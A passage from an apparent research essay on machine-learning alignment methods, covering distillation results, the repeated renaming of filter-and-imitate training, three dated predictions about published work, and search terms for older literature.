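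The reported results partly support this objection. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares ways to merge specialists into a student with 1.7 billion parameters. With teachers of the same size, the methods did about equally well on the specialists' own tasks. With teachers of 8 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3% of their skill on a group of agent tasks, but lowered the student's scores on other tasks by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation, the fashionable method, recovered 73.3% and lowered the other scores by only 3.3 points. *MOPD* reports that a stronger teacher from outside the student's line of training made learning unstable, and one run collapsed after about 18 steps.

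Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment techniques share the same failure modes. They recommend putting extra effort into techniques that fail in different ways, and suggest keeping some in reserve in case conditions change. One candidate is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. Developers would have to train its long-term version from scratch with new methods, so it does poorly on the standard-code condition, and researchers who wait for convenient techniques would be slow to try it.

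One reply is that the value of the outside ideas is disputed. In the discussion under *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, one commenter was not convinced that thinking of models in terms of personas, one of Ngo's examples, had produced "anything of value". Another thought it had helped to guide research on how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. The other reply, which Ngo concedes, is that mainstream researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise and to connect their work to the existing literature. The lack of that habit let the filter-and-imitate loop acquire so many names.

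Convenience also has some value, because a safety technique helps only if developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that requires little effort or expense. Repeated adoption is therefore good evidence that a technique is practical, but weak evidence that it is sufficient.

### Three predictions

These predictions are inferences from a small and mixed record. They concern only what researchers and developers publish, because outsiders can't check the rest.

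1. By 31 December 2027, at least two developers of general-purpose language models will publish reports of on-policy distillation in which one teacher specialises in safety, for example in refusing dangerous requests. Only reports published after 5 December 2026 count. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) already describes something close, with one teacher for medical risk assessment and six for other abilities, but that system is specific to medicine. The prediction fails if fewer than two such reports appear.
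2. At least one paper at the 2027 NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR conferences will give a new name to a method that meets all four conditions for filter-and-imitate training, without citing the cross-entropy method, Dayan and Hinton, or expert iteration. The prediction fails if a search of the three conferences' papers finds no example.
3. Until 31 December 2028, no developer will report that it trained a released general-purpose model with debates judged by people. A single such report would refute this, and would also count against the idea that techniques wait for their expensive input to become cheap. Debates judged by another AI system do not count.

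The prediction about safety teachers is the most likely to be wrong. A developer could train safe behaviour into every specialist, or add it after the merger, and either would make a separate safety teacher unnecessary. The prediction about a new name is the most likely to hold, since the loop is easy to derive and the conferences publish thousands of papers a year.

### What to search for before naming a method

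Since names are a poor guide, a better starting point is a plain description of the update: what the system samples, where the score comes from, how the score becomes a weight, and how often the system draws new samples. Zhang organises on-policy distillation in a similar way, by the terms in the formulas. Each kind of update then has older names to look up:

- For refitting a distribution to its best samples, try "cross-entropy method", "estimation of distribution" and "iterative maximum likelihood".
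- For imitation weighted by a score, try "reward-weighted regression", "relative entropy policy search" and "expectation-maximisation" together with "reinforcement learning".
- For copying a stronger version of the same model, try "expert iteration" and "classification-based policy iteration".
- For correcting a learner in situations it reached itself, try "DAgger", "interactive imitation learning" and "exposure bias".
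- For splitting activations into a few parts, try "sparse coding" and "dictionary learning".

Following citations backwards can be just as quick, and three steps lead from *DeepSeek-V4* to work published 24 years earlier. In its description of on-policy distillation, *DeepSeek-V4* cites work by two other groups, one from 2024 and the other the Thinking Machines post from 2025. That post cites Ross and colleagues, who name SEARN (2009) and conservative policy iteration (2002) as forerunners.

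The older papers are most useful for their warnings. The guarantee in Ross and colleagues' 2011 paper is strong only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the same weakness in language models, where even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after the student has made a mistake. A researcher who had read the 2011 paper would have known to test for this before training.
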